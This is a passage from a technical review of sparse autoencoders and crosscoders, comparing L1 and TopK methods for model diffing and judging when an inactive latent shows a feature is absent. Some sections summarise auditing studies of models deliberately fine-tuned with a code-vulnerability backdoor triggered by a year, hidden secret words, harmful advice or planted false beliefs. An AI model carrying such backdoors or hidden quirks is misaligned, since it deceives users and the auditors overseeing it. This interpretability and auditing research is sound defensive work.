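| Llama 3.1 8B | about 64 | 80.2% | 45.0% | 58.0% | 40.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | about 128 | 80.3% | 39.3% | 65.6% | 46.9% |

The adaptive method explains less variance in every row and has fewer dead latents in all but the first. With about 32 active latents on Llama, it leaves 80% of the variance unexplained, so it could be missing many features. A researcher who wanted to treat a zero as evidence that a feature is absent would have little reason to prefer it in that setting.

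Plain L1 appears only in the Pythia experiments. With about 22 active latents, it reduced magnitudes by around 25%. The adaptive weights are meant to remove this shrinkage but only partly did so. With about 128 active latents on Pythia, the adaptive method's reconstructions had 87.6% of the original magnitude, compared with 95.4% for TopK.

### The wrong number of active latents

A dictionary can go wrong even when features don't overlap. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) used features that were all perpendicular, so the irrepresentable condition held easily for the true dictionary. Their smallest simulation had five features in 20 dimensions. Each feature was on for 40% of inputs, so two were active on average. The first feature tended to occur with each of the other four.

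A BatchTopK autoencoder with an L0 of 2 learned all five feature directions. With an L0 of 1.8, a positive component of the first feature's direction also appeared in every latent for the other four features. When the first feature tended not to occur with the others, this component was negative. This happened even though training started from the correct dictionary.

Mixing correlated features in one latent reduces the squared error, as a simplified case shows. Suppose two features have strength 1 when on, and the L0 is too low for the first ever to use a latent of its own. The autoencoder can then do no better than predict the first feature from the second. If the first is on in 60% of inputs where the second is on and 27% of inputs where it is off, the bias should contain 0.27 of the first feature, and the second feature's latent should add the remaining 0.33. If the percentages are 20%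 and 53%, the latent should contain −0.33 of the first feature.

Negative components can cause false zeros. If the encoder uses the same mixture as the decoder, the first feature lowers the second latent's reading by 0.33 whenever it is present. The second latent then outputs zero when the second feature is present but faint, even though the two features are perpendicular.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's larger simulation had 50 features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 11 active at a time. An L0 of 11 gave the correct dictionary. An L0 of 18 left many latents correct but mixed features in others, and an L0 of 5 corrupted every latent. At an L0 of 5, the corrupted dictionary had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true one, so a researcher who compared them by reconstruction error would choose the wrong dictionary. They also prove that when L0 is too low, the true dictionary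 is not even a local minimum of the error. Gribonval and Schnass's result does not rule this out because it concerns the L1 objective.

Errors learned when L0 is too low are hard to correct by raising it later. Many latents stayed wrong when L0 rose from 2 to 11 during training, but the autoencoder learned the correct features when L0 was gradually lowered from 20 to 11. It seems safer to start with too many active latents than too few.

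JumpReLU autoencoders showed broadly the same pattern, but their L0 tended to stay near the correct value over a wide range of penalties. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that BatchTopK's single threshold can be too strict for some latents and too loose for others, whereas JumpReLU has a separate threshold for each latent.

One proposed check, which needs no known features, is to train several autoencoders with different values of L0 and compute the average absolute cosine similarity between decoder directions in each. Latents that mix features share components, which raises the average. In the simulation, the average was lowest at the true L0. On Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Tests that predict labelled concepts from a few latents also gave their best results at roughly that L0.

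Many public autoencoders have an L0 below 100, and Minder and colleagues used 100 for their Gemma crosscoder. The right value may differ between layers, dictionary sizes and types of dictionary, so 100 was not necessarily too low for their crosscoder. The minimum is also sometimes broad, and the researchers recommend the check mainly for ruling out values that are clearly wrong.

### L1 and TopK on the same data

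*SynthSAEBench* is the largest direct comparison of the two approaches. Its synthetic data has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Roughly two-thirds of the features form trees in which a specific feature can be active only if a more general one is, as with "golden retriever" and "dog". Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained dictionaries with only 4,096 latents because they expect real dictionaries to have fewer latents than the model has features. At least 12,288 features, three-quarters of the total, therefore have no latent of their own under any method.

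For the features that do have a latent, the relevant measure is recall, the percentage of a feature's occurrences on which its latent is active. The remaining occurrences are false zeros. Accuracy would be misleading, because almost all features are off on any given input. Supervised classifiers trained on the 4,096 most common features were 99.98% accurate but still missed 3.2% of occurrences.

The classifiers reached an F1 score, which combines recall with precision, of 0.97, while the best autoencoder, a Matryoshka autoencoder, reached about 0.88. Matryoshka autoencoders are a variant of BatchTopK in which the first few latents must also reconstruct the input by themselves, which encourages them to represent general features. The activations contained enough information to identify nearly every occurrence of the common features, so most of the autoencoders' errors came from the method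 rather than the data.

The comparison matched the number of active latents by adjusting the L1 penalty during training. BatchTopK and JumpReLU performed about equally well. The overall pattern was the same in a version with deeper trees, where L1 did poorly on every measure.

But L1 learned the most accurate directions of any method when the researchers made each feature's strength vary widely between inputs, a result they could not explain. F1 scores fell for every method because faint occurrences were hard to distinguish from interference. An L1 dictionary may therefore be useful for finding a feature's direction in such data, even if an inactive latent is weak evidence that the feature is absent.

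L1 also had no dead latents as long as the penalty increased gradually at the start of training. BatchTopK had some at an L0 of 15, despite the auxiliary loss, but far fewer than in the spiked model.

For all methods, raising L0 from 15 to 45 increased recall and lowered precision. At least over this range, a larger L0 therefore makes an inactive latent stronger evidence that its feature is absent, but an active latent weaker evidence that its feature is present. If L0 is far too high, the mixing described in *Sparse but Wrong* can distort the latents' directions.

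The benchmark also tested matching pursuit, a greedy method similar to the one that recovered the masked variable earlier, but here the method had to learn its dictionary instead of being given it. It explained the most variance but scored poorly on the true features. As the overlap between features increased, its reconstruction improved while the features it learned got worse. The researchers conclude that the method's extra flexibility lets it fit the interference.

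A smaller experiment finds a clearer advantage for TopK. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained a toy network to compress 32 features into 8 dimensions. Each feature was on for 5% of inputs. The network kept 22 of them and dropped the 10 least important, so for those 10 a report of absence would be correct. Bal then trained autoencoders with 128 latents on the network's activations and counted how many of the 22 had a latent with a closely matching direction:

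| L1: active latents | L1: features matched | TopK: active latents | TopK: features matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14.7 | 15% | 12.9 | 11% |
| 10.7 | 23% | 9.0 | 23% |
| 7.9 | 27% | 6.0 | 53% |
| 4.4 | 77% | 4.0 | 100% |

L0 mattered more than the choice of method. On average, only about one of the 22 features was active at a time, so every L0 tested was too high, and both methods improved as L0 got closer to the true number. TopK was clearly better only at the sparser settings, where it also had slightly fewer active latents.

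Bal also measured shrinkage by keeping the same latents active and refitting their strengths. With about four latents active, refitting raised the L1 activations by 22.5% but changed the TopK activations by only 0.05%. Like the other corrections that only resize activations, it left inactive latents at zero.

### The right direction with a silent latent

A latent can match a feature's direction and still not activate when the feature is present. Bal checked this for all 22 features in two autoencoders. In the well-trained one, 2 of the 22 matched latents never activated when their feature was present. In the poorly trained one, 17 never did. Some of these latents had almost the same direction as their feature, with a cosine similarity of 0.9998. A researcher who looked only at such a latent's activations would conclude that the feature never occurred, even though its direction was in the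 dictionary.

In the poorly trained autoencoder, one cause was competition under TopK, where other latents repeatedly filled the available places. The other cause, which appeared even in the well-trained autoencoder, was that the toy network had saved space by giving some pairs of features exactly opposite directions. A latent can't have a negative activation, so one that activates for the first feature in a pair doesn't activate for the second.

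Bal ignored the sign when matching latents to features, as is common, so the latent matched to a feature could represent its opposite. Some of these latents may therefore be correctly inactive when the feature is present, and another latent might represent the feature properly. But anyone who uses the same matching rule on a real model could mistake this inactivity for evidence that the model lacks the feature.

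In these pairs, deleting the silent latent had no effect because it was contributing nothing, but adding or subtracting its direction changed the feature in the network's output. An auditor who only deleted latents would have concluded that the direction was unrelated to the feature.

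## L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders on base and fine-tuned models

When Lindsey and colleagues compared the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet with that of its base model, the relative decoder norms of their crosscoder's million latents fell into three obvious groups. Most latents were shared, and four to five thousand were exclusive to each model. The gaps between the groups made the exclusive latents look like a real product of fine-tuning, but most of these latents were not immediately interpretable. Lindsey and colleagues called their results very preliminary and said they had cherry-picked the clear examples.

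Kissane and colleagues (2024), in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, found the same three groups in a much smaller pair, the base and chat versions of Google's Gemma 2 2B. Their crosscoder had 16,384 latents, of which about 225 were exclusive to the chat model and 60 to the base model. The base-only latents were often hard to understand at a glance. L1 crosscoders therefore seem to produce the three groups quite reliably, but the groups might come from the L1 penalty rather than the models, since Complete Shrinkage turns a gradual difference into a sharp one.

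### Two crosscoders, two answers

Minder and colleagues trained an L1 and a BatchTopK crosscoder on the same Gemma pair. Both used layer 13 of 26, had 73,728 latents, and learned from 100 million tokens of web text and 100 million of chat. The researchers tuned both to about 100 active latents per token. On held-out text, the L1 crosscoder explained about 84% of the variance and the BatchTopK one about 88%. They gave very different accounts of what fine-tuning had changed:

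| Label | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Chat-only | 3,176 | 134 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Base-only | 1,437 | 5 |

With the L1 crosscoder, 24 times as many features appeared to be missing from the base model as with the BatchTopK crosscoder, and nearly 300 times as many appeared to be missing from the chat model. The models, layer and text were the same, so most of this difference must come from the training method.

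Minder and colleagues applied Latent Scaling to 50 million tokens to find out which labels were wrong. This test uses least squares to measure how well a chat-only latent explains the base model's activations. Many of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents had reconstruction ratios as high as those of shared latents, which suggests Latent Decoupling. Error ratios among its chat-only latents reached about 0.5, a sign of Complete Shrinkage. The BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only latents had error ratios close to zero, and their reconstruction ratios did not overlap with those of shared latents.

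Minder and colleagues counted a chat-only label as false when the ratio was above 0.6. By that criterion, 2,132 of the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only labels were false (67.1%), compared with one of the BatchTopK crosscoder's 134.

### Looking for the missing copies

When Latent Decoupling splits a feature, the base model's copy is still in the dictionary, so it should be detectable. Minder and colleagues compared the chat decoder of every chat-only latent in the L1 crosscoder with the base decoder of every base-only latent, and found 109 pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.9. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, no chat-only latent matched any latent with a relative decoder norm below 0.6 this closely.

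They then checked whether the two latents in each pair were strongly active on the same inputs. In about 60% of the pairs, the latents were active mainly in different contexts, and in a few they were almost never active together. For those few, the chat-only label is only partly right, because both models have the direction but the chat model uses it where the base model does not.

The 109 pairs show that decoupling happens, but they could account for only about 5% of the 2,132 false labels. For the other two thousand or so features, the crosscoder may rebuild the base model's version from several base latents, which also counts as decoupling. Some of these features may instead really be missing from the base model, and the ratio may be high only because other features with similar directions occur in the same contexts. In that case, the 67.1% figure is too high.

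The figure may also be too low. Minder and colleagues describe the ratios above 0.6 as reconstruction ratios, and no error ratio was that high, so a latent affected only by Complete Shrinkage would not have counted as false.

Another result suggests that the L1 latents are often mixtures. L1 chat-only latents that were active more often tended to have higher error ratios, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Shrinkage alone would not be expected to cause this, because its cut-off depends on how strong a feature is, not how often it occurs. A latent that responds to many things, some of them present in the base model, would produce this pattern. The BatchTopK crosscoder showed no such correlation.

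Minder and colleagues also tested Kissane and colleagues' crosscoder. Under the usual cut-offs, it had 265 chat-only latents. About 18% of them had reconstruction ratios within the middle 95% of those for shared latents, and their error ratios were even higher than in the newer L1 crosscoder. Neel Nanda worked on both projects, so the check is not fully independent. But the older crosscoder differed in size, web text and how it marked conversation turns, so the faults are unlikely to come from one unlucky training run.

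### Five pairs of models

The same comparison on four more pairs gave the same ranking. Two of them are base and chat versions of Meta's Llama models. Another compares Gemma's chat model with Meditron3, a version fine-tuned on medical text. The last compares a small Qwen reasoning model with Nemotron, which NVIDIA made from it by further reinforcement learning. The labels in the table mean "exclusive to the fine-tuned model":

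| Fine-tuned model | L1: labels | L1: false | BatchTopK: labels | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67.1%) | 134 | 1 (0.7%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (49.5%) | 97 | 13 (13.4%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58.1%) | 17 | 2 (11.8%) |
| Nemotron (Qwen 1.5B) | 59 | 58 (98.3%) | 0 | none to test |
| Meditron3 (Gemma 2 2B) | 246 | 235 (95.5%) | 0 | none to test |

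Depending on the model pair, 49.5% to 98.3% of the L1 labels were false. Minder and colleagues give a range of 0% to 13.4% for BatchTopK, but the zeros come from the two pairs where it produced no labels, so no false rate can be calculated for them. In the other three pairs, the range is 0.7% to 13.4%. Over all five pairs, 4,706 of 7,767 L1 labels were false (61%), compared with 16 of 248 for BatchTopK (6%).

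L1 did worst on the two pairs where fine-tuning was narrowest. It produced fewer false labels there, down from over a thousand to 235 and 58, but the number of correct labels fell faster. An auditor checking a small update would find that almost none of an L1 crosscoder's labels were correct. The drop in false labels fits the theory of decoupling, since splitting a shared feature only helps if the two models use it differently.

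BatchTopK's low false rate has a cost, which appears when one counts the latents with low Latent Scaling ratios regardless of how long their decoders are:

| Fine-tuned model | L1: ratios below 0.2 | BatchTopK: ratios below 0.2 | L1: ratios below 0.4 | BatchTopK: ratios below 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B chat | 13 | 301 | 201 | 979 |
| Llama 3.1 8B chat | 234 | 382 | 765 | 1,263 |
| Llama 3.2 1B chat | 24 | 137 | 236 | 517 |
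| Nemotron (Qwen 1.5B) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Meditron3 (Gemma 2 2B) | 7 | 13 | 21 | 55 |

BatchTopK found at least as many of these latents as L1 in every row, but only a minority of them get the label based on their decoder norms. On Gemma, 979 latents had ratios below 0.4 and only 134 had the chat-only label. On Meditron3, 55 had ratios below 0.4 and none had the label. So a BatchTopK crosscoder's label is usually right, but the lack of a label is poor evidence that both models have the feature.

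### How much depends on the threshold

The ratio of 0.6 that separates true labels from false ones is a choice. The test for chat-specific latents described earlier, from the same paper, is stricter. Their published counts and rankings for Gemma make it possible to estimate the false rates at other thresholds:

| Highest ratio allowed | L1: false chat-only labels | BatchTopK: false chat-only labels |
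|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | at least 99% | more than half |
| 0.4 | at least 93% | about 5% |
| 0.6 | 67% | 0.7% |
| 0.8 | at least 6% | at most 0.7% |

The 67% and 0.7% figures depend on the threshold. Nearly all the L1 labels might pass at a threshold of 0.8, and at 0.2 most of the BatchTopK labels fail too. BatchTopK is better at every threshold where the comparison is clear.

The right threshold depends on the claim. A threshold of 0.6 may be strict enough to claim that the chat model has much more of a feature. The claim that the base model lacks the feature is stronger, and some of the best-known BatchTopK latents hardly support it. One of them responds to personal questions, especially about Gemma itself, with an activation of 57 on "When were you scared?" and 16 on "When are people scared?" Its reconstruction ratio is 0.43, so the base model may well have the feature in a weaker or rarer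 form. A latent that detects false statements by the user has a ratio of 0.33.

The comparison is also circular, because Minder and colleagues designed Latent Scaling to detect two particular faults of the L1 penalty and then used it to show that BatchTopK avoids them. A fault that Latent Scaling can't detect, such as a feature whose direction has rotated in the base model, would not count against either method.

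Their interpretability scores offer some independent support. They had Llama 3.3 70B explain each latent from examples of text that activated it, then tested whether the explanation could be used to tell new active examples from inactive ones on similar subjects. In the L1 crosscoder, the chat-only latents with the highest ratios scored clearly worse than those with the lowest. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, scores were about the same across the range of ratios. This may partly explain why Lindsey and colleagues could not interpret most of their exclusive latents, though nobody has published Latent Scaling results for Claude 3 Sonnet.

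### Adding the missing features to the base model

A more direct test uses the models' behaviour. Adding certain features to the base model's activations should make those activations more like the chat model's if the base model lacks the features, but should help little or do harm if it already has them.

Minder and colleagues took the base model's activations on a chat transcript and added the chat decoders of a chosen set $S$ of latents, each multiplied by its activation:

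$$\mathbf{h}_S(x) = \mathbf{h}^{\mathrm{base}}(x) + \sum_{j \in S} f_j(x)\,\mathbf{d}^{\mathrm{chat}}_j.$$

They fed the result into the remaining layers of the chat model and measured the KL divergence between its next-token predictions and the chat model's normal ones. The KL divergence is zero when two sets of predictions are identical. They used 512 conversations with responses written by the chat model. The two models differ most at the start of a response, where the divergence was more than three times its average over the whole response, so the researchers also reported results for the second to tenth tokens.

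For a fair comparison, the experiment used the 3,176 chat-only latents from the L1 crosscoder and the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative decoder norms. Each set was split in half by relative decoder norm. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, adding the top half reduced the divergence on early tokens by 50%, while the bottom half reduced it by 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the top half did about as well as the bottom half or worse, so the ranking by decoder norm failed to identify the latents that reduced the divergence most.

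The L1 crosscoder still contained useful latents. When the researchers ranked the same 3,176 latents by Latent Scaling instead, the top half did almost as well on early tokens as BatchTopK's. A larger run on 700,000 tokens of other people's chat transcripts showed the same trends.

This is the best evidence that Latent Scaling measures something real, because calculating the ratios doesn't involve the chat model's predictions. It is less direct evidence that features are absent from the base model. Only 134 of the 1,588 latents in BatchTopK's top half score high enough for the chat-only label, so the test supports the ranking more than the label. A latent can also fail the test because it has little effect on the next token, even if the base model lacks its feature.

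Part of the effect may come from the conversation format. Input to chat models includes special markers, called template tokens, that show where each turn begins and ends. About 40% of BatchTopK's chat-only latents were active mainly on these tokens. When Minder and colleagues replaced the base model's activations with the chat model's only at the template tokens, predictions improved as much as, or slightly more than, they had with the most chat-specific half of the latents.

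This matters for claims of absence because a base model is trained on little text containing these markers. Kissane and colleagues avoided Gemma's official template because it often "breaks the base model". One of BatchTopK's chat-only latents responds to requests for detailed answers, and 93% of its activations are on template tokens. The base model might well represent such a request at the word "detailed" without carrying that information forward to the template tokens. The chat-only label would then be accurate at those tokens but would wrongly suggest that the base model doesn't represent the request at all.

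### What the crosscoders left out

Both crosscoders captured only part of the difference between the models. To measure this, Minder and colleagues combined each crosscoder's full reconstruction of the chat activations with the base model's reconstruction error. For both methods, this reduced the divergence by 59% over whole responses and by 78% on early tokens. They also combined the reconstruction of the base activations with the chat model's error, which is the part of the chat activations that the crosscoder failed to capture. This second combination did slightly better than the first over whole responses, but more than twice as badly on early tokens.

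So once a response is under way, the part of the chat model that neither crosscoder describes affects its behaviour at least as much as the part they do describe. This is a serious problem for anyone who searches the dictionary for a difference and finds none, because the search covers only the latents, and a large share of what distinguishes the two models is outside them. BatchTopK does not reduce this problem, since its totals were almost identical to those of L1, but it does improve the labelling of the differences in the dictionary.

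### Training on the difference instead

Dumas and colleagues, three of the researchers behind the Gemma comparison, responded with the autoencoder mentioned earlier, which learns from the chat model's activations minus the base model's and is often called a difference SAE or diff-SAE. They compared it with the crosscoder on the same patching test:

| Method | Divergence removed by the reconstruction | Divergence removed by the error |
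|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder | 60% | 60% |
| Difference SAE | 88% | 30% |

(The figures in a row can add up to more than 100% because the effects of the two parts on the predictions overlap.)

The advantage was larger for the latents most specific to the chat model. With only the latents whose Latent Scaling ratio was below 0.3 or below 0.6, the difference SAE removed 40% to 60% of the divergence, while the crosscoder and an ordinary autoencoder trained on the chat model alone each removed 10% to 20%. The difference SAE had many more latents below these thresholds, but that probably does not explain its lead, because a version with only 2,304 latents in total still removed 37% and 55%, and 82% with all its latents. Dumas and colleagues concluded that it was unclear whether crosscoders should be the default method for comparing models.

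This is a strong case for using difference SAEs to find what fine-tuning changed, but they discard the information needed to decide what a model lacks. If a feature has strength 1 in the chat model and is missing from the base model, the difference is 1. If its strengths are 3 in the chat model and 2 in the base model, the difference is also 1, although both models have the feature. An active latent in a difference SAE shows that something changed on that input, and an inactive one suggests that nothing did, at least along that direction. Neither shows whether the base model has the feature, so Dumas and colleagues still needed Latent Scaling to identify the chat-specific latents.

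*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) also favours difference SAEs. The researchers fine-tuned SmolLM2-360M, a very small language model, to write code with a security hole when a year-based trigger appeared. A difference SAE isolated features related to this backdoor significantly better than a crosscoder did. However, the crosscoder's L1 penalty covered only the latent activations, not the separate lengths of the two decoders. Including those lengths encourages a standard L1 crosscoder to form exclusive latents, so the comparison is a little unfair to crosscoders. It also doesn't directly bear on the false-label rates above.

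### When the answer is known

Nobody knows which features chat-tuning added to Gemma. Researchers have a better idea of what a crosscoder should find when they fine-tune a model to have one specific quirk. *Delta-Crosscoder* tested whether a crosscoder could find the quirk in each of ten such models, with one to nine billion parameters. Some had learned a false fact from invented documents, such as that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F for a cake. Others hid a secret word, gave harmful advice, or had acquired a preference for cats from training on strings of numbers.

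A method passed if at least one of its top latents both responded to relevant text and changed the model's behaviour when the researchers added it to the activations or subtracted it:

| Method | Models on which it found the change |
|---|---|
| Delta-Crosscoder | 10 of 10 |
| Crosscoder with designated shared latents | 6 of 10 |
| BatchTopK, 200 active latents | 4 or 5 of 10 |
| BatchTopK, 400 active latents | 4 of 10 |

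(The paper gives a total of four for BatchTopK with 200 active latents, but lists five models by name.)

An ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder missed at least half of the changes that researchers had deliberately made, and doubling the number of active latents did not help. The researchers were testing their own method against rivals, so a team focused on tuning BatchTopK might have done better. But the result agrees with the empty columns for Nemotron and Meditron3, and with the theory that BatchTopK is biased towards shared latents. An empty list from BatchTopK is therefore weak evidence that a fine-tuned model has no narrow quirks.

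A method designed to find small differences might also report differences that don't exist. To test this, the researchers ran Delta-Crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. This run produced the scores close to ½ mentioned earlier, and "shared" is the correct label for every latent because the models were the same. None of the latents passed the behavioural test. The same check would be useful for L1 crosscoders, because any exclusive latent would be false by construction and identifying it as false would not require Latent Scaling or a threshold.

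*Delta-Crosscoder* raises a harder problem because, for most of the quirks, adding the latent's direction to the base model also produced the quirk. With the cake latent, a base model began to endorse the claim about 450°F, which it had correctly rejected before. With a latent from a model trained on risky financial advice, that model's base version began to recommend harmful financial decisions. The paper concludes that, at least for the harmful advice, the capability was already in the base model but normally inactive.

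If that is right, even a correct "fine-tuned-only" label would show only that the original model seldom uses the feature, not that it lacks it. But the cake experiment suggests caution about the inference. The belief about 450°F came from invented documents, so the original model presumably did not hold it, and steering produced it anyway. Fine-tuning usually leaves a model's parameters close to their original values, so the original model may respond to a new direction much as the fine-tuned model does. Steering can evidently push the original model along the direction, but determining whether the model ever activates the direction without steering requires examining its own activations.

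### Other designs and other kinds of comparison

Crosscoders that reserve latents for each model have not solved the problem for fine-tuned pairs. Jiralerspong and Bricken had good results with their design on unrelated models, but they report that it can struggle when one model is a fine-tuned version of the other. In preliminary experiments they found "mirror features", which are latents exclusive to one model that resemble latents exclusive to the other. This looks like Latent Decoupling again, because when the models hardly differ, the most useful latents to put in a reserved block are copies of shared features.

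*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) proposes a different tool for reasoning models and notes that crosscoders depend on rules applied after training to decide which latents belong to which model. The 0.9 cut-off is one such rule.

Between models trained separately, crosscoders may make the opposite error and overestimate what the models have in common. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* drew this conclusion from a standard crosscoder that labelled many latents as shared although their two decoders were nearly perpendicular. That would make "shared" an unreliable label too. But there is no reason to expect two models trained from scratch to store the same feature in the same direction, so a low cosine similarity between them is not much evidence either way. Low similarity would be more informative between a base model and its fine-tuned version, where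 directions mostly stay the same. In the Gemma pair, 90% of the shared latents in the L1 crosscoder had a cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with 61% in the BatchTopK crosscoder. BatchTopK's larger group of shared latents may therefore include some that changed direction in fine-tuning, or that combine a different feature from each model.

*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) also uses decoder norms, in this case to track when features appear during training. It trained crosscoders on 32 snapshots of the language model Pythia, with a separate decoder for each snapshot. It treats a feature's decoder norm as a direct measure of how strongly the feature is present in that snapshot, and reports checking this assumption with linear probes. Most features began to form around step 1,000 of training, and those that depend only on the preceding token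 formed earlier than more complex ones.

Each near-zero decoder in such a timeline is taken to mean that the model did not yet have the feature. The penalty in these crosscoders also applies to each snapshot's decoder separately, so it could remove a feature from a snapshot where it is present but still faint. The penalty is meant to approximate a count of active latents, which should distort strong features less than a plain L1 penalty does. It could still remove faint ones, and this would always make features seem to appear later and more suddenly than they did. The order in which features appear is probably more reliable than the dates, as long as the features compared grow to a similar strength.

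## Concepts a model has and its autoencoder lacks

Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them. In 2024, researchers at the company searched their largest autoencoder for the model, which had 34 million latents, and found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. If they had treated a missing latent as a missing concept, they would have wrongly concluded that Sonnet had no concept of the other boroughs.

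The search may have missed some boroughs that do have latents. For each concept, the researchers gave Sonnet a phrase ending with the concept's name and took the five most active latents on the last token. Sonnet wrote a description of each latent, and a person judged whether any description singled out the concept. A borough whose latent was only weakly active or badly described would have counted as missing. Sonnet's knowledge of the boroughs doesn't prove that it represents each one at the layer the autoencoder covered, but it makes it hard to defend a blanket claim that they are absent from the model.

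### How common a concept must be

How often a concept appears in the training text largely determines whether it gets a latent. The same researchers trained dictionaries of roughly 1, 4 and 34 million latents and looked for 100 to 200 names in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. Common names nearly always had a latent and very rare ones seldom did. In all three dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of its own latent at a frequency slightly below

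$$\frac{1}{\text{number of latents that ever activate}}.$$

Only about 12 million of the 34 million latents ever activated, so a concept had to appear at least once in about 12 million tokens to get its own latent. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion working latents.

If the rule also holds for smaller dictionaries, a dictionary with 73,728 latents, the size of the crosscoders for Gemma 2 2B, has an even chance of covering a concept that appears about once in 74,000 tokens. A concept that appears once in a million tokens would occur about 200 times in the crosscoders' 200 million training tokens and would still probably not get a latent. The rule comes from single-word names in one model, so it is only a rough guide for a concept like flattery, which has no fixed wording. But many of the concepts auditors worry about are rare in ordinary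 text, so their latents would probably be missing even if the model has the concepts.

The autoencoders' training text closely resembled Sonnet's own, so the researchers couldn't tell which of the two affected whether a concept got a latent. If Sonnet itself represents rare concepts only faintly, some of the missing latents reflect a real weakness in the model, which would lend some support to absence claims.

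Switching from L1 to TopK doesn't help an autoencoder learn rare concepts, except where it reduces the number of dead latents. More working latents would help, as would training text in which the concept is common. A larger dictionary also needs more text, perhaps in proportion to its size, if each latent takes a certain number of examples to learn.

The reconstruction may still hold information about a concept when no single latent represents that concept, as with sycophancy in the Llama crosscoder. For example, if a dictionary has one latent for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State, the two together identify New York City.

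### General latents with gaps

An auditor may also find a suitable latent and then trust its silence too much. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied latents for the first letter of a word. This is a convenient test because the right answer is never in doubt. The earlier example of a "starts with S" latent that stays silent on "short" comes from their work on an autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B. The model could spell "short", and a linear probe could read the first letter from its activations. (A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on labelled examples of activations.)

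The latent for the word "short" had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of only 0.12 to the probe's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it was about five times as active on "short" as the main latent was on other words, so it added about as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main latent did on those words. Zeroing the "short" latent affected the model's choice of first letter far more than zeroing any other latent. When the researchers first removed the "starts with S" component from its decoder, zeroing it no longer had a significant effect. So the feature was present and the model was using it, even though the main latent was inactive.

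Chanin and colleagues call this absorption and reproduced it in a small simulation with four perpendicular features and an L1 autoencoder with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder learned all four correctly. When the second feature could occur only alongside the first, the first latent switched off whenever the second feature was present, and the second latent's decoder became the sum of both features.

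This resembles the earlier substitution example, in which one merged direction replaced two true ones, but it is harder to correct. In that example, the dictionary still contained both true directions. After absorption, the specific feature's own direction is gone. Let $\mathbf{p}$ be the general feature and $\mathbf{c}$ the specific one, both of length one and perpendicular. The dictionary now contains

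$$\mathbf{p} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{c}}{\sqrt{2}},$$

and the signal $\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{c}$ has only one exact description, which gives $\mathbf{p}$ a coefficient of zero. An exact solver, a smaller penalty or a least-squares refit would all return the same zero.

Sparsity pressure causes absorption when features form a hierarchy. TopK and BatchTopK favour absorption just as L1 does, because it reduces the number of active latents needed by one. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model autoencoders they tested, and changing the dictionary size or L0 did not remove it. As on synthetic data, a higher L0 made the latents miss fewer words but activate wrongly more often.

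A larger dictionary helps with rare concepts but may make absorption worse. Of three dictionaries trained for Claude 3 Sonnet, the smallest had one latent for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven narrower ones. Each extra specific latent could absorb part of a general feature. In the extreme case, a dictionary could have a latent for every common instance of a general concept but none for the concept itself.

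### Latents compared with linear probes

First letters are a special case. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested latents on a wide range of concepts, using 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. For each task, it compared ordinary probes trained on the activations of Gemma 2 9B with probes that could use only a limited number of latents, usually 16 or 128. These were the latents whose average activations differed most between the two classes.

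With plenty of balanced training data, the researchers used validation data to choose the best method for each of 113 tasks. They chose a latent-based probe for 14 of them, and the average result on new data was slightly worse than if they had chosen only from ordinary probes. The latents also did not help when examples were scarce or one class was rare. When some labels were wrong, a latent-based probe did no better than ordinary logistic regression.

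This doesn't show that the autoencoder lacked most of the concepts, since a probe that does slightly worse with 128 latents still recovers most of the information. Two individual cases are more useful for judging absence claims.

One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English text with an AUC of 0.99, where AUC is the chance that the latent ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. On French translations the AUC fell to 0.64, and the latent did not activate at all on the French phrase itself. A researcher who relied on this latent would have concluded that French texts about living rooms did not activate the concept. One plausible cause is that the dictionary had split the concept by language and another latent covered the French phrase.

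Not every latent is this narrow. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge was, on average, the most active latent on sentences about the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek. But judging what an activation of zero means requires knowing how reliably a latent activates when its concept is present. The Anthropic researchers had trouble measuring this, partly because it is hard to generate an unbiased sample of texts about a concept. They could more easily score whether a latent's activations matched its description, but that score doesn't help to interpret a zero.

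In the other case, the latent existed but had the wrong label. One latent identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic description was about names of researchers and scientific authors. Searching the descriptions for "Italy" would have missed it. Sparsity did not cause this false absence, so choosing between L1 and TopK would not prevent it. The latent would have been found by looking for latents that activate on known examples of places in Italy.

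### Harmful requests

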